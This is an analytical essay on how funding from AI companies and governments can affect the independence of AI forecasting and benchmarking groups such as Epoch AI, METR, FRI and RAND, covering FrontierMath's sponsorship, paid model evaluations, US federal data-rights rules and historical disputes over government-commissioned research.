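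OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the Tier 4 result, rounded to 98%, in its first paragraph. OpenAI had paid for the original problems, Tier 4 and the audit, and had now used FrontierMath to promote two major models. The score is still plausible, since competitors' models had already reached almost 90% on the same problems, and Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that Astra's solution was close to his own. But a high score is better advertising when the benchmark is known for being almost impossible, so a sponsor gains from the benchmark's reputation as well as from its own score.

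### How Epoch changed its terms

Besides ownership of future benchmarks, Sevilla promised in his June 2025 article that Epoch would give AI companies equal access, either by publishing a benchmark or by offering access to any company for a fee. Epoch would also tell all contributors about funding without being asked, and it wouldn't release a benchmark without naming its funders. The written clarification had already included a promise to tell contributors, before they agreed to take part, who could see their work.

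FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, was a good test of these promises. It consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Nobody has the answers, so a sponsor can't get them early. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. For some problems, the verifier just puts numbers into an equation.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns this benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to anyone. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. The money helps pay the mathematicians who write the problems and verifiers. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot.

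Epoch kept its promises on ownership and disclosure here. Equal access is harder to judge without knowing the price. A company with the verifiers can check thousands of attempts automatically and perhaps train a model on the ones that pass, while everyone else has to email a proposed solution to Epoch and wait. This advantage does less damage than one on an ordinary test, where practice can produce a score that overstates a model's general ability. A solution to an open problem is useful to mathematicians however the company found it. Epoch also retires solved problems and doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark that a company could advertise.

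OpenAI still owns the original FrontierMath. Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access alongside the scores, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the disclosure under a chart of the results.

### "AI in 2030" and Google DeepMind

A sponsor's influence would be harder to see in a forecast for 2030 than in a benchmark, because the forecast depends much more on its authors' judgement and a benchmark produces scores that other people can question. The clearest example of such a forecast is *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch published in September 2025.

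The first of the report's two parts projects growth in investment, computing power, training data, chips and energy, and assesses whether a shortage of any of them would stop AI systems from scaling up further. The second projects what AI will be able to do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, partly by extending trends in benchmark scores.

Owen's summary of the findings, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), says that if the trends hold, investment in AI will reach hundreds of billions of dollars and AI will need gigawatts of power. Every bottleneck Epoch examined looked surmountable. By 2030 AI should be able to write scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proofs into a form computers can check, and answer complex questions about laboratory procedures in biology. Owen added that the effects on society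 could come much later than the abilities, and that the delay would vary between fields. For instance, software would probably change sooner than drug development.

These findings suit Google DeepMind, which spends heavily on computing power and so has an interest in the conclusion that scaling can continue rather than stop in 2027. The report's topics suit the company too. Google DeepMind is unusually strong in two of the four fields, as it is well known for its work on protein structures and weather forecasting. An appendix covers AI's potential to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, a convenient subject for a company that owns large data centres.

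There is better evidence that the conclusions were Epoch's own and that its researchers didn't need a sponsor to persuade them that scaling could continue. Epoch had done a lot of work on the bottlenecks to scaling before this report came out. In 2025 it also released GATE, an economic model in which AI automation can lead to explosive growth and which is not on its list of paid work.

Epoch's forecasts for mathematics were also too cautious. It expected AI to help mathematicians formalise proofs by 2030, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. This suggests that Epoch did not exaggerate AI's prospects in mathematics to suit Google DeepMind, but the evidence is limited because an AI company can also have reasons to prefer modest forecasts, such as avoiding regulation.

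Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names Google DeepMind as its sponsor on the title page and attributes all the views and conclusions to the authors. This is much better disclosure than readers of FrontierMath got in November 2024. It still leaves out who chose the four fields, whether Google DeepMind commented on drafts, and whether it could have stopped publication. The last omission matters most to a reader who wants to know what Google DeepMind would have done with a report that predicted the end of scaling. None of the findings look dictated by the sponsor, but the choice of subjects may well reflect its interests.

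### The Rosetta Stone paper and paid evaluations

Google DeepMind was more closely involved in the "Rosetta Stone" paper, which its researchers co-wrote. Old and new models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, since developers drop a benchmark once it becomes too easy. The paper therefore compares models indirectly, using overlaps in the benchmarks they were tested on. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

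Epoch AI's public index uses the method and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch says it helped to identify a possible acceleration in AI's abilities around April 2024. Google DeepMind is also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, though Rohin Shah, one of its research scientists, wasn't sure the company would use the results.

The choice of benchmarks could bias an index that ranks Google's models against their competitors in Google's favour. For example, including many mathematics tests would help a company whose models are best at mathematics. Epoch launched the index independently, which reduces this risk, and readers can compare the ranking with the individual scores that Epoch publishes. The collaboration therefore seems fairly safe, and Google DeepMind could benefit from the method whatever the ranking.

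Paid evaluations are riskier because the client is buying a judgement of its own product. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to assess the mathematical abilities of its Grok 4 model. Epoch's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* begins by disclosing the payment and stating that Epoch kept full editorial control.

The evaluation was mixed. Grok 4 was the best available model at working through medium-hard school competition problems by long calculation, and professional mathematicians thought it might be the best at finding relevant papers. But it lacked spatial intuition and showed little of what people would call creativity. In tests by the independent group MathArena, it scored 12% or 21% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, depending on the prompt.

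Epoch also criticised its client's marketing. It called some charts in xAI's launch post misleading because xAI had reported scores with the model using Python, a programming language, on two school competitions designed for people working by hand. One problem asks how many sets of three whole numbers in a certain range satisfy a condition, which a short program can find by trying them all. xAI had also marked its model's answers to another competition itself and explained little about how. Epoch added that no AI company at the time met the standard it wanted for such marking, and that the misleading charts didn't undermine its overall conclusion.

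This is good evidence that a group can publicly criticize an AI company that pays it. But Epoch still depended partly on xAI for information. Epoch had only limited access to Grok 4 Heavy, the stronger version of the model, because it couldn't be tested automatically. xAI suggested a way to approximate Grok 4 Heavy's performance and supplied what xAI considered the model's best solutions to three hard problems. Epoch found some mistakes in these solutions, but it couldn't tell from xAI's selection how often the model failed.

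Google DeepMind bought a similar evaluation of Gemini Deep Think in 2025. In 2026 it paid Epoch to test its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, a benchmark owned by OpenAI, one of its main competitors. Epoch could accept because its contract with OpenAI lets it test anyone's models. DeepMind probably wanted more than a flattering result, since it chose a competitor's benchmark.

### How AI companies differ from other clients

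An investor who pays for a forecast usually wants it to be accurate, because a wrong one loses money. An AI company, however, may benefit if other people believe a wrong forecast. Overestimates of what its models can do attract customers and investors, while underestimates of their danger make regulation less likely. Readers therefore can't correct for the sponsor's interest by adjusting every forecast in the same direction, and need to know why the company commissioned the work.

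AI companies also control access to what the forecasters study. If a power company refuses to help Epoch estimate how much electricity AI will need, Epoch can find other sources, but only OpenAI can let someone test an unreleased OpenAI model. Epoch was still undecided about such tests in June 2025, but in 2026 it got access to GPT-5.4 before release. It published the scores, including the comparison between withheld and shared problems, so its worry about confidentiality agreements doesn't seem to have come true in that case. A company that disliked the results could still refuse access the next time without breaking a contract or cancelling a payment, so readers can't learn about this kind of pressure from disclosed fees.

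AI companies have a strong interest in when an evaluation appears, as well as in its results, because timing affects publicity. OpenAI gave Epoch permission to disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath just before the o3 launch. An evaluation can influence thousands of news stories if it comes out on the day of a launch, but may influence almost none a month later. A company can therefore benefit from deciding when Epoch gets access or may speak, even if Epoch writes every word.

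AI companies and their suppliers also compete for these researchers. Besiroglu and three other employees left Epoch to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating work with AI and presumably wants AI companies as customers. Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, left to start Apollo Research, which studies AI safety. Researchers who might later work for an AI company, or sell to one, have a reason to stay on good terms with it whether or not it is a client. I know of no Epoch result that changed because of this.

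Epoch has a financial interest in AI's success beyond its contracts. Its diversified investment portfolio includes AI and semiconductor shares. It reasons that any gains from them would give it more money when its work matters most. This makes sense for budgeting, but it means that a forecast of slower AI progress could reduce the value of Epoch's savings if investors believed it.

### METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

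METR, which also tests AI models, reported no income from fees in 2024. It apparently wasn't selling evaluations to AI companies that year, so it had no sales to lose by publishing bad news about them.

But METR still needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. Refusing payment removes the pressure to win the next contract, but not the pressure to keep access. It also requires donors who will pay for work that AI companies could easily afford. Epoch gets some of the same benefit when METR is its client, because METR has no model to sell or score to promote.

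FRI's work on AI companies' capability scaling policies is much harder to assess. These policies set out the safeguards a company must have in place as its models become more dangerous, for example if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company might use forecasts of how much a model would increase that risk, and how much a safeguard would reduce it, to decide when to act. FRI describes some of this work as partnerships, but it hasn't named the companies or published the forecasts it gave them.

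It also isn't clear whether the companies paid. FRI reported no fees in 2023 or 2024, so it may have done the work for free or after 2024. Even without a fee, the pressure on its conclusions could be considerable, because a strict safeguard can delay a product. A company can also act on a reassuring forecast and ignore a worrying one, and outsiders wouldn't see either.

FRI does have one check on this work. Its chief executive says it shows its funders confidential details of such cases and asks them to assess the work's value. The funders can see more than the public, and they don't profit from a company's launch. But they have already paid for FRI's research, so their assessment is much less independent than an outside critic's would be. FrontierMath's critics could challenge Epoch because the paper and OpenAI's score were public, whereas only FRI, its partners and its funders can examine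 its advice on scaling policies.

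## Work paid for by governments and limits on publishing it

Government contracts often restrict what researchers may publish and when, because departments have policies to defend and the questions they ask researchers can reveal decisions they haven't announced. Departments usually have no AI model to sell, though, so they have less reason than AI companies to want a high benchmark score.

### What governments have bought

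From 2011 to 2015, IARPA bought research on forecasting methods through a tournament. It paid five teams to answer the same questions in different ways to see which was most accurate. Most of the results are public. The Good Judgment team described its methods in journals and released its volunteers' forecasts for other researchers to use. The comparison of most interest to the intelligence agencies came out in the press. In 2013 Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the best volunteers were about 30% more accurate than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret information.

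INFER, a forecasting platform for US policymakers, is harder to classify as a government purchase. It began in 2020 as Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It later moved to the University of Maryland laboratory that Open Philanthropy had funded, and then to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Anyone could take part and see the combined forecasts. Because a donor covered much of the cost, officials could use the forecasts without buying them and had little claim to keep the results private.

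Epoch's work for governments is mostly private advice.

| Buyer or user | What it got | What the public got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IARPA | A four-year contest between forecasting methods | Journal articles and the Good Judgment team's data |
| US policymakers using INFER | Forecasts about technology and security | The questions and combined forecasts |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations in 2024 and 2025 | No listed publication |
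| UK AI Security Institute | Consultations in 2025 | No listed publication |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | A private report and a data insight on AI chips | The data behind the report, and the data insight |
| EU AI Office | Consultations in 2025 and 2026 | No listed publication |

The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of the UK technology department, so those two rows may describe some of the same work. In 2025, Epoch AI also gave unpaid briefings to members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the UK government's AI directorate.

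Epoch AI doesn't recommend policies, but it will estimate their effects. It gives the example of a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and point out that keeping that number small would require a higher threshold.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of this kind at 10^25 calculations, and the EU AI Office enforces it. If the office asked Epoch how many developers a threshold ten times higher would cover, companies that learned of the question would suspect that the office was considering a change. They could then delay or resize their training runs in the hope of escaping the rule. Epoch could protect the office's plans and still inform the public by publishing estimates for a range of thresholds.

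### From tender to final report

AI forecasting groups have published little about their government contracts, but organisations that evaluate public programmes have worked under similar ones for decades. In *Research Ownership, Communication of Results, and Threats to Objectivity in Client-Driven Research*, Metcalf (1998) followed a US federal research contract from start to finish. He was president of Mathematica Policy Research, which earned part of its income from such contracts, and he drew on the company's disputes with agencies.

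| Stage | What outsiders can see | How the agency can delay or stop publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tender | The request for proposals | Never ask the question |
| Award | The contract and most of the winning proposal, on request | Write a restriction into the contract |
| Research | Interim reports that the agency has cleared | Refuse to clear interim results |
| Draft review | Usually nothing | Ask for changes or refuse to accept the report |
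| Release | The report, once the agency issues it | Hold it for a policy review |
| After the contract | The report and usually the data, on request | Classify the report or claim a legal exemption |

An agency starts by publishing a request for proposals, which describes the problem, the work and how the agency will choose a winner. After the award, anyone can request the contract and the winning proposal under the Freedom of Information Act, although the winner can protect some parts as commercially sensitive. Losing bidders often make such requests to see how the winner planned to do the work. Outsiders can therefore find out exactly what the agency asked for, while readers of *AI in 2030* know less about what Google DeepMind requested.

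Much less is available while the work is under way, which can take five years or more. During this time, the researchers can't release drafts or unfinished results without permission, and outsiders can't get these documents through the Act. The rules were looser in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers running experiments with guaranteed incomes could typically publish a report after waiting 60 to 90 days. By 1998, federal contracts tended to give researchers no automatic right to publish before the contract ended. Sometimes the agency wants to publish sooner than the researchers do. In some of the early experiments, officials wanted to announce good preliminary results, but the researchers wanted to wait for the final ones.

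An agency has the most influence near the end of a project, when it decides whether to accept the report and when to release it. Metcalf considered these decisions the client's main way to influence what a report contained. Depending on the case and on who was describing it, the agency was either ensuring quality or distorting the findings. Agencies had also penalised some contractors for releasing results early.

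A long review can do more damage to a forecast than to an evaluation of an existing programme. For example, FRI's work on ForecastBench suggested that AI could match top human forecasters in roughly a year if trends continued, which interested senior US national security officials. FRI published that work, but if a government client had held it for nine months, about three quarters of the warning time would have passed before anyone else heard about it.

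Once the contract is over, researchers regain most of their freedom. They can request their own report under the Freedom of Information Act and publish it, regardless of the contract's restrictions. Metcalf concluded that agencies had little power over what was eventually published but considerable power over when, and he found most of them friendly to research. But he excluded consulting and work under security restrictions. AI forecasting groups do a lot of consulting for governments, so his conclusions apply to only part of their work.

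Classification can stop publication altogether. An agency may classify a forecast because it draws on secret information, or because its subject would reveal what intelligence agencies are watching. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must generally submit related writing for review before publication, even years later. A group can avoid these restrictions by using only public information, as the IARPA volunteers did, but officials may find the results less useful. FRI's chief executive expects policy researchers to give AI forecasting systems confidential documents, and he has heard that this is especially important to decision-makers. If he is right, more government forecasts will rest on evidence that outsiders can't check.

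### The US rules on who may publish

US civilian agencies have long used two main clauses to settle who may publish the results of a contract.

The usual data-rights clause in US federal contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-General* (2014). It gives the government unlimited rights to use and distribute any data the contractor first produces under the contract. The contractor may also publish the data unless a federal law forbids it, the contract expressly restricts it, or the data depend on material that the government supplied with restrictive markings. "Data" means any recorded information, including written reports and sets of probabilities.

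The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007) sets nearly the opposite default. The contractor may not use, release or publish anything first produced under the contract without written permission from the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. The ban on use would be a serious problem for a group that maintains databases, such as Epoch, which couldn't add figures it had collected for the government to its own public data without permission.

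The choice between the clauses depends on the kind of work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data and Copyrights* reserves the special-works clause mainly for material that the government will use itself or whose distribution it has a specific need to limit. Examples include reports and surveys that involve no research, and collections of data whose early release could harm an agency's regulatory work. Results of the contractor's own research fit neither category. An original study of how experts assess an AI risk should therefore normally come under the general clause, while a list of the companies that a planned rule would cover could easily come under the special-works clause. Much of Epoch's work falls between these two examples because it involves collecting public data and then estimating what companies haven't disclosed.

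Agencies covered by these rules may restrict a university's reporting of unclassified research only if a statute provides for it, but they may restrict other contractors by writing the restriction into the contract. Tetlock could therefore find the same study easier to publish if he did it at the University of Pennsylvania rather than at FRI. Almost none of this applies to the Defense Department, which has its own rules on data and is a likely buyer of forecasts about military AI.

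The government is rewriting its purchasing rules under an executive order of April 2025. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 27*, put the new data rules into effect at the General Services Administration, a large federal purchasing agency, from 3 November 2025. Both clauses keep their wording, but the rules no longer prescribe the special-works clause. Agencies must instead state their rights in such work in each contract, and may negotiate them. The change isn't yet permanent. By 23 June 2026 the government had issued the first four of the twelve proposed rules that will formally revise the whole regulation, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

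AI forecasting groups now have more room to negotiate a right to publish. But agencies can still use the old clause restricting publication, and one in a hurry may copy it into the contract. A small nonprofit that doesn't read the data-rights terms closely could sign away its right to publish.

### Freedom of information in the US, the UK and the EU

The Freedom of Information Act is most useful for obtaining finished evaluations. It lets US agencies withhold classified records and internal advice given before a decision, and courts have sometimes treated an outside consultant's advice as internal. It also doesn't cover Congress or the Congressional Budget Office, and FRI has given presentations to the Budget Office. A request for records of a consultation on AI policy could therefore fail.

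Metcalf thought the US might be the only country where governments commissioned policy research on the understanding that it would eventually be public. He remarked that if he himself released a paper he had co-written for a Canadian province, he could be charged with treason against the queen. The UK and the EU have since passed laws on access to official documents, although both sets of laws protect decisions that officials are still making.

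Under the UK government's standard short-form contract, a supplier needs the buyer's written consent to publicise the work. Under a separate protocol on social research, departments are supposed to publish finished studies within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version, but private advice is less likely than a formal study to be covered. Anyone can also request the work under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, though a department may withhold material about a policy it is still developing if the public interest favours secrecy. Once it has made the decision, it can no longer use this exemption for statistics used as background to that decision. Epoch's counts of chips or models would probably qualify as statistics, but a panel's judgement about a future risk might not.

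ARIA is an exception because Parliament left it outside the Freedom of Information Act when creating it in 2022. The public therefore can't use the Act to obtain Epoch's private report from the agency.

The European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, normally owns the work it buys under its standard service contract. Regulation 1049/2001 gives people in the EU a right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would seriously undermine a decision it hasn't yet made, unless there is an overriding public interest. It can sometimes withhold internal opinions even after the decision. If Epoch advised on a threshold for regulating AI models, the companies affected might have to respond to the proposal without seeing the advice.

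### Two disputes at the US Department of Agriculture

The best-documented case of a US agency rewriting researchers' conclusions is the evaluation of WIC, a programme that provides food, nutrition education and health care referrals for low-income pregnant women, new mothers and young children. The Department of Agriculture hired the Research Triangle Institute to do the evaluation in 1979. It took about six years instead of two and a half, and cost $5.9 million instead of $3.9 million. Some of the delay improved the research. After an outside advisory panel recommended a new design under a medical researcher, the department replaced the principal investigator with David Rush, who spent nine months redesigning the study.

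In February 1985 the researchers delivered a final draft that satisfied all the technical comments from staff at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). *GAO's Review of USDA's National WIC Evaluation Report and Follow-up Issues* (Fultz 1990) is testimony to Congress by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. It reports that senior USDA officials then took nine months to review the draft's policy implications, a step that normally took about eight weeks. During that time the department replaced the researchers' summaries with a "compendium of results" written by its own staff.

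The department's reviewers thought the original summary presented WIC "more favorably than justified by the data", according to Education Week's *Agency Downplayed WIC’s Merits, G.A.O. Asserts* (1990). The GAO compared both versions with the full five-volume report and found one minor error in the researchers' summary and substantial flaws in the department's compendium. The compendium reduced more than 100 diet-related measurements to five and gave readers the impression that the researchers couldn't tell whether WIC affected late fetal deaths, when they had found a significant reduction of 2.3 deaths per 1,000.

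The findings were still in the five volumes, so the department didn't suppress them. But most people who need a result for a speech or a budget read only the summary. The department also printed only 50 copies of the complete report, because it had misunderstood the printing regulations, and the first printing was unreadable.

The GAO published its criticism in *Food Assistance* (1989) and advised the department to put any reservations in a separate letter. The department said it would do this in future. The same arrangement would suit a forecast that officials distrust. They could release the group's probabilities unchanged and explain in the letter why they expect something different.

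The department also cancelled a follow-up study of the children in 1984 because it feared that too few families would take part. It estimated participation at 45%. The researchers had already updated contact details for 82% of those eligible, and the GAO thought the department should at least have asked some of the families before cancelling. The study would have cost about $2 million. By 1989 the department was considering a more comprehensive study of new families that would cost between $16 million and $22 million. No contract term on publication would have helped, because the researchers had no results to publish.

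In the WIC case, the department made its own programme look worse. Seven years later, its staff pressed Mathematica to make school lunches look better. Mathematica's 1993 study found that the lunches provided at least a third of the recommended daily amounts of key nutrients, but contained more fat than dietary guidelines allowed. The staff and Mathematica disagreed over a comparison between children who ate the lunches and children who didn't.

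These two groups may differ in other ways that affect what they eat, such as appetite, and in an ordinary regression those differences can look like effects of the lunches. When Mathematica tried to correct for this problem, known as selection bias, most of the measured nutritional benefits disappeared but the increase in fat remained. The researchers considered the corrected results their best estimate, but the department's staff wanted them to report only the uncorrected ones.

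The staff may have had a scientific reason, because corrections for selection bias make estimates less precise and are harder to defend. But Mathematica could have reported both sets of results with their margins of error and let readers judge. The staff also objected when Mathematica showed the corrected results to senior officials of the same department, and criticised it for this in a written performance review that other agencies could consult before giving it a contract. Metcalf was defending his own company, but the review, which Mathematica obtained in April 1997 through a freedom-of-information request, supports part of his story.

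Senior officials learned about the high fat content partly because a subcontractor leaked it to one of them, in breach of the contract. The leak made the finding more prominent in later policy discussions. The staff who manage a study and the officials who will use it can evidently have different interests, so a group may be safer if its contract lets it brief both.

Researchers and agencies have responded to such disputes by agreeing on more in advance, sometimes even the layout of the tables. This makes it harder for either side to change the method after seeing the results. The approach suits forecasting tournaments well. IARPA set the questions and the scoring before anyone knew the outcomes, which left little to dispute afterwards. Forecasts of how much a policy would reduce a risk are more open to dispute, because officials have to use them long before anyone can score them.

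Metcalf also thought that competition for future contracts could protect objectivity. A research organisation expects to outlast the current administration, and the next one may have opposite policies, so it would eventually lose work if it were known for favouring either side. Epoch seems to have a reputation for impartiality. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that people in federal policy circles in Washington don't see it as having "motivated reasoning", though her comment comes from a selection of testimonials that Epoch published. The argument is weaker for a group that depends on one agency, because the staff who write its performance reviews may stay through several administrations and will remember if the group embarrassed them.

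### A programme that changed before the report appeared

Research can influence policy most during the review period, when the public can't see it. In late 1974, with unemployment high, Congress created Special Unemployment Assistance for people whose previous jobs weren't covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. Mathematica surveyed recipients in 1976 for a report that Congress had required from the secretary of labor.

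Its draft concluded that 60% of recipients had lost their jobs through seasonal layoffs and that 55% had worked for schools. More than three quarters of the unemployed school workers had returned to their old jobs before the survey. Much of the money apparently went to school staff between terms.

Congressional staff briefed by Mathematica called its conclusion that most recipients were seasonal workers "irresponsible". But soon afterwards, new rules excluded school employees who had a "reasonable assurance" of returning to work. The report came out in 1977 as an independent study instead of the secretary's official report. By then, its most politically sensitive findings described features of the programme that had already changed.

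The timing suggests that the briefing contributed to the change, though Metcalf doesn't prove that it did. If so, the research was useful to policymakers well before publication. But school employees who lost their benefits had no chance to check the survey first. A private forecast for a government carries the same risk. An accurate forecast can improve a decision without being published, but officials may act on a wrong one before anyone outside can find the mistake.

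### The dispute over FRI's confidential advice

Besides giving confidential advice to US national security officials, FRI has informed research at US and UK government agencies, its chief executive wrote in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said FRI was in contact with the UK technology department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. He considered FRI's potential to inform decisions at these agencies highly important but could share few details.

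FRI reported no fees in 2023 or 2024, so donors probably paid for any advice it gave governments in those years. Giving advice for free makes FRI more independent in some ways, since an agency can't withhold payment or refuse to renew a contract. But there may also be no tender or contract for outsiders to request, and no clause giving FRI the right to publish. In that case, only officials could read research that donors funded for the public benefit.

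A commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* objected that it isn't enough to say forecasts have informed a policy, and that defenders of forecasting were assuming the influence was good. Another commenter thought FRI might have made AI companies' safety policies worse, but admitted that it was hard to tell without more details. The median superforecaster in FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risks put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter gave the figure as 1% and thought even that was far too low to guide decisions.

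FRI answered that its confidential work on these policies had mostly concerned AI's effect on biological and cybersecurity risks. It said that superforecasters and specialists had tended to agree on these subjects so far, and that it would soon publish some of its private cybersecurity research. This agreement is only modest evidence that the two groups are right. Both groups' forecasts of AI's capabilities had disappointed FRI's chief executive because they often underestimated progress. If officials received private forecasts with the same bias, they may have prepared too little or too late, and nobody outside could have seen the forecasts to warn them.

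The chief executive agreed with his critic that evidence was needed. He said FRI had relied mainly on the funders who see its confidential details, and he hoped to publish more case studies. FRI also has targets for being cited more often by prominent publications. Citations are easy to check, but they measure attention, and an official can cite a forecast to support a decision already made. The funders' assessments are better evidence of influence, but FRI presumably can't show funders anything classified, so their assessments are probably weakest for its national security work.

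Eva, a commenter who works unpaid on the Social Science Prediction Platform, suggested a broader check in which forecasting groups would pool their unpublished projects and roughly estimate their effects. She offered to describe her own cases privately to an outside observer. She was sure that the organisations and governments interested in forecasts spent more than $100 billion a year in total, though she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. The observer would need to know what share of a budget the forecasts had informed and how much of that spending they had changed. For example, if forecasts informed 2% of a $1 billion budget and changed how an agency spent 5% of that $20 million, they would have redirected $1 million.

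The original post's author distrusted estimates that multiply a small percentage by a huge sum. Eva replied that she meant an actual share of spending, which an organisation could track, not a small chance of a large effect. Her method would still not show whether the redirected $1 million did more good in its new use. To judge that, an observer would have to see the forecasts, ask officials what they would otherwise have done, and find out later what happened.

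## RAND and the long-term government contract as a model

RAND has sold research to the US government since 1948, mostly under long agreements with a few agencies. AI forecasting groups advise some of the same officials but have no such long-term sponsor. RAND's record is long enough to test how well a steady sponsor protects researchers from pressure.

### The break with Douglas Aircraft

RAND began in 1946 as a project that the US Army Air Forces funded inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. General Henry "Hap" Arnold started it to continue the scientific advances of the Second World War. He gave its 200 researchers wide freedom to study subjects from aerodynamics to economics and psychology, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors.

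Project RAND's staff advised the Air Force on which aircraft it needed while working for Douglas, a company that built aircraft. Rival manufacturers could expect the project to favour Douglas or to let Douglas see their designs. Douglas, in turn, worried that the Air Force would give it fewer contracts to avoid looking biased.

RAND became an independent nonprofit on 14 May 1948, but the Air Force contract stayed with Douglas until 1 November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The new organisation needed its own money, and the Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million. In 1952 Ford enlarged its loan so that RAND could study a wider range of subjects.

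RAND had escaped one conflict of interest, but it still had another because the Air Force was still its main client. By the late 1960s and 1970s it had expanded into education, welfare reform and health insurance, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, a 2020 article.

### The rules for federally funded research centres

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a body that an outside organisation runs for a government agency under a long-term agreement. RAND runs four. The Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security each sponsor one. The fourth has many sponsors, and RAND's *About NSRD* lists the defence secretary's office, the Navy and the defence intelligence agencies among them.

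The traditional rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In 2025 the government issued a plainer version, *FAR Overhaul*, as part of rewriting its purchasing rules. Nearly all agencies have adopted the interim texts, and the government proposed a permanent rule for this part on 18 September 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

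An agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five more at a time. The agency must also keep its support reasonably steady. With this assurance, researchers can report an unwelcome result without risking the next year's salaries. But the centre depends on its sponsor. If the sponsor no longer needs it and no other agency takes it over, the government must phase it out.

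The assurance covers the centre as a whole more than any particular study. HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701425F0240* describes one Air Force order for two RAND studies, one on the future fleet of refuelling aircraft and the other on air defence for bases. The order pays for about 13 staff. The Air Force placed it without inviting other bids, whereas Mathematica competed for its government contracts. But an Air Force office that disliked RAND's last study can still choose a safer subject for the next one.

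RAND recovers its costs on this order but earns no fee. It therefore makes no profit that could fund other research, and the public benefits only if RAND can publish the two studies. Nearly all of RAND's federal contracts also reimburse overheads at negotiated rates, so it isn't working at a loss.

FFRDCs get more access than ordinary contractors to sensitive government data, companies' confidential information, and government staff and facilities. This could be very valuable to forecasters. Epoch has to estimate the size of data centres from public evidence, whereas an FFRDC might see the real figures if the government had collected them. Other researchers couldn't check a forecast based on those figures, though. An FFRDC must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, so the sponsor can know much more about the work than the public does.

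This access is why an FFRDC can't compete with other organisations for federal contracts, except for a contract to run an FFRDC. A centre that has read other companies' confidential data would have an unfair advantage when bidding against them. An FFRDC may work for agencies other than its sponsor only when the private sector can't do the work. *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the wording on competition has become firmer. Under the old text, it was "not the Government's intent" that centres use their privileged access to compete. Under the new text, they "must not" do so.

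A centre barred from bidding for contracts has less reason to flatter customers, but it also can't easily replace a sponsor it has offended. RAND avoids much of this problem because the ban doesn't apply to a centre's parent organisation, so RAND's other divisions can bid for contracts on health or education.

Before renewing an agreement, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre, whether anyone else could do the work, and whether the centre has kept its objectivity and independence. The head of the agency makes the final decision, which gives some protection against pressure from the staff who manage individual studies, such as the pressure in the school lunch dispute. But the client is still judging its own adviser's independence, and an Air Force secretary, for example, would be a poor judge of RAND's objectivity after RAND had criticised the secretary's favourite aircraft.

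FFRDC status also doesn't prevent conflicts of interest. In 2006 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also runs FFRDCs, reviewed a plan to buy F-22 fighters under a single contract covering several years. The institute's president sat on the board of a company that supplied parts for the aircraft. Congress approved the plan but required a new cost analysis from a different FFRDC, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. RAND did the analysis and estimated that the plan would save between $274 million and $643 million. The Air Force had estimated $225 million.

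Getting a second opinion was a good response to the conflict, but Congress got it from RAND, which the Air Force sponsors. RAND's estimate favoured the Air Force's plan even more than the Air Force's own figure did. RAND may well have been right, but a centre without Air Force funding would have been more convincing.

### RAND's income in fiscal 2025

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to 30 September 2025 show total income of $555.7 million, including investment gains.

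| Source | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts in which the client gets something in return | $335.0 million | 60% |
| Grants from governments and foundations | $91.2 million | 16% |
| Contributions | $96.7 million | 17% |
| Investments | $30.1 million | 5% |
| Other | $2.7 million | Under 1% |

RAND's main income statement combines contracts and grants into one figure, but a note to the accounts separates them. By that breakdown, RAND earned about 60% of its income and received about a third as grants and gifts. Federal agencies supplied 92% of its US contract and grant income.

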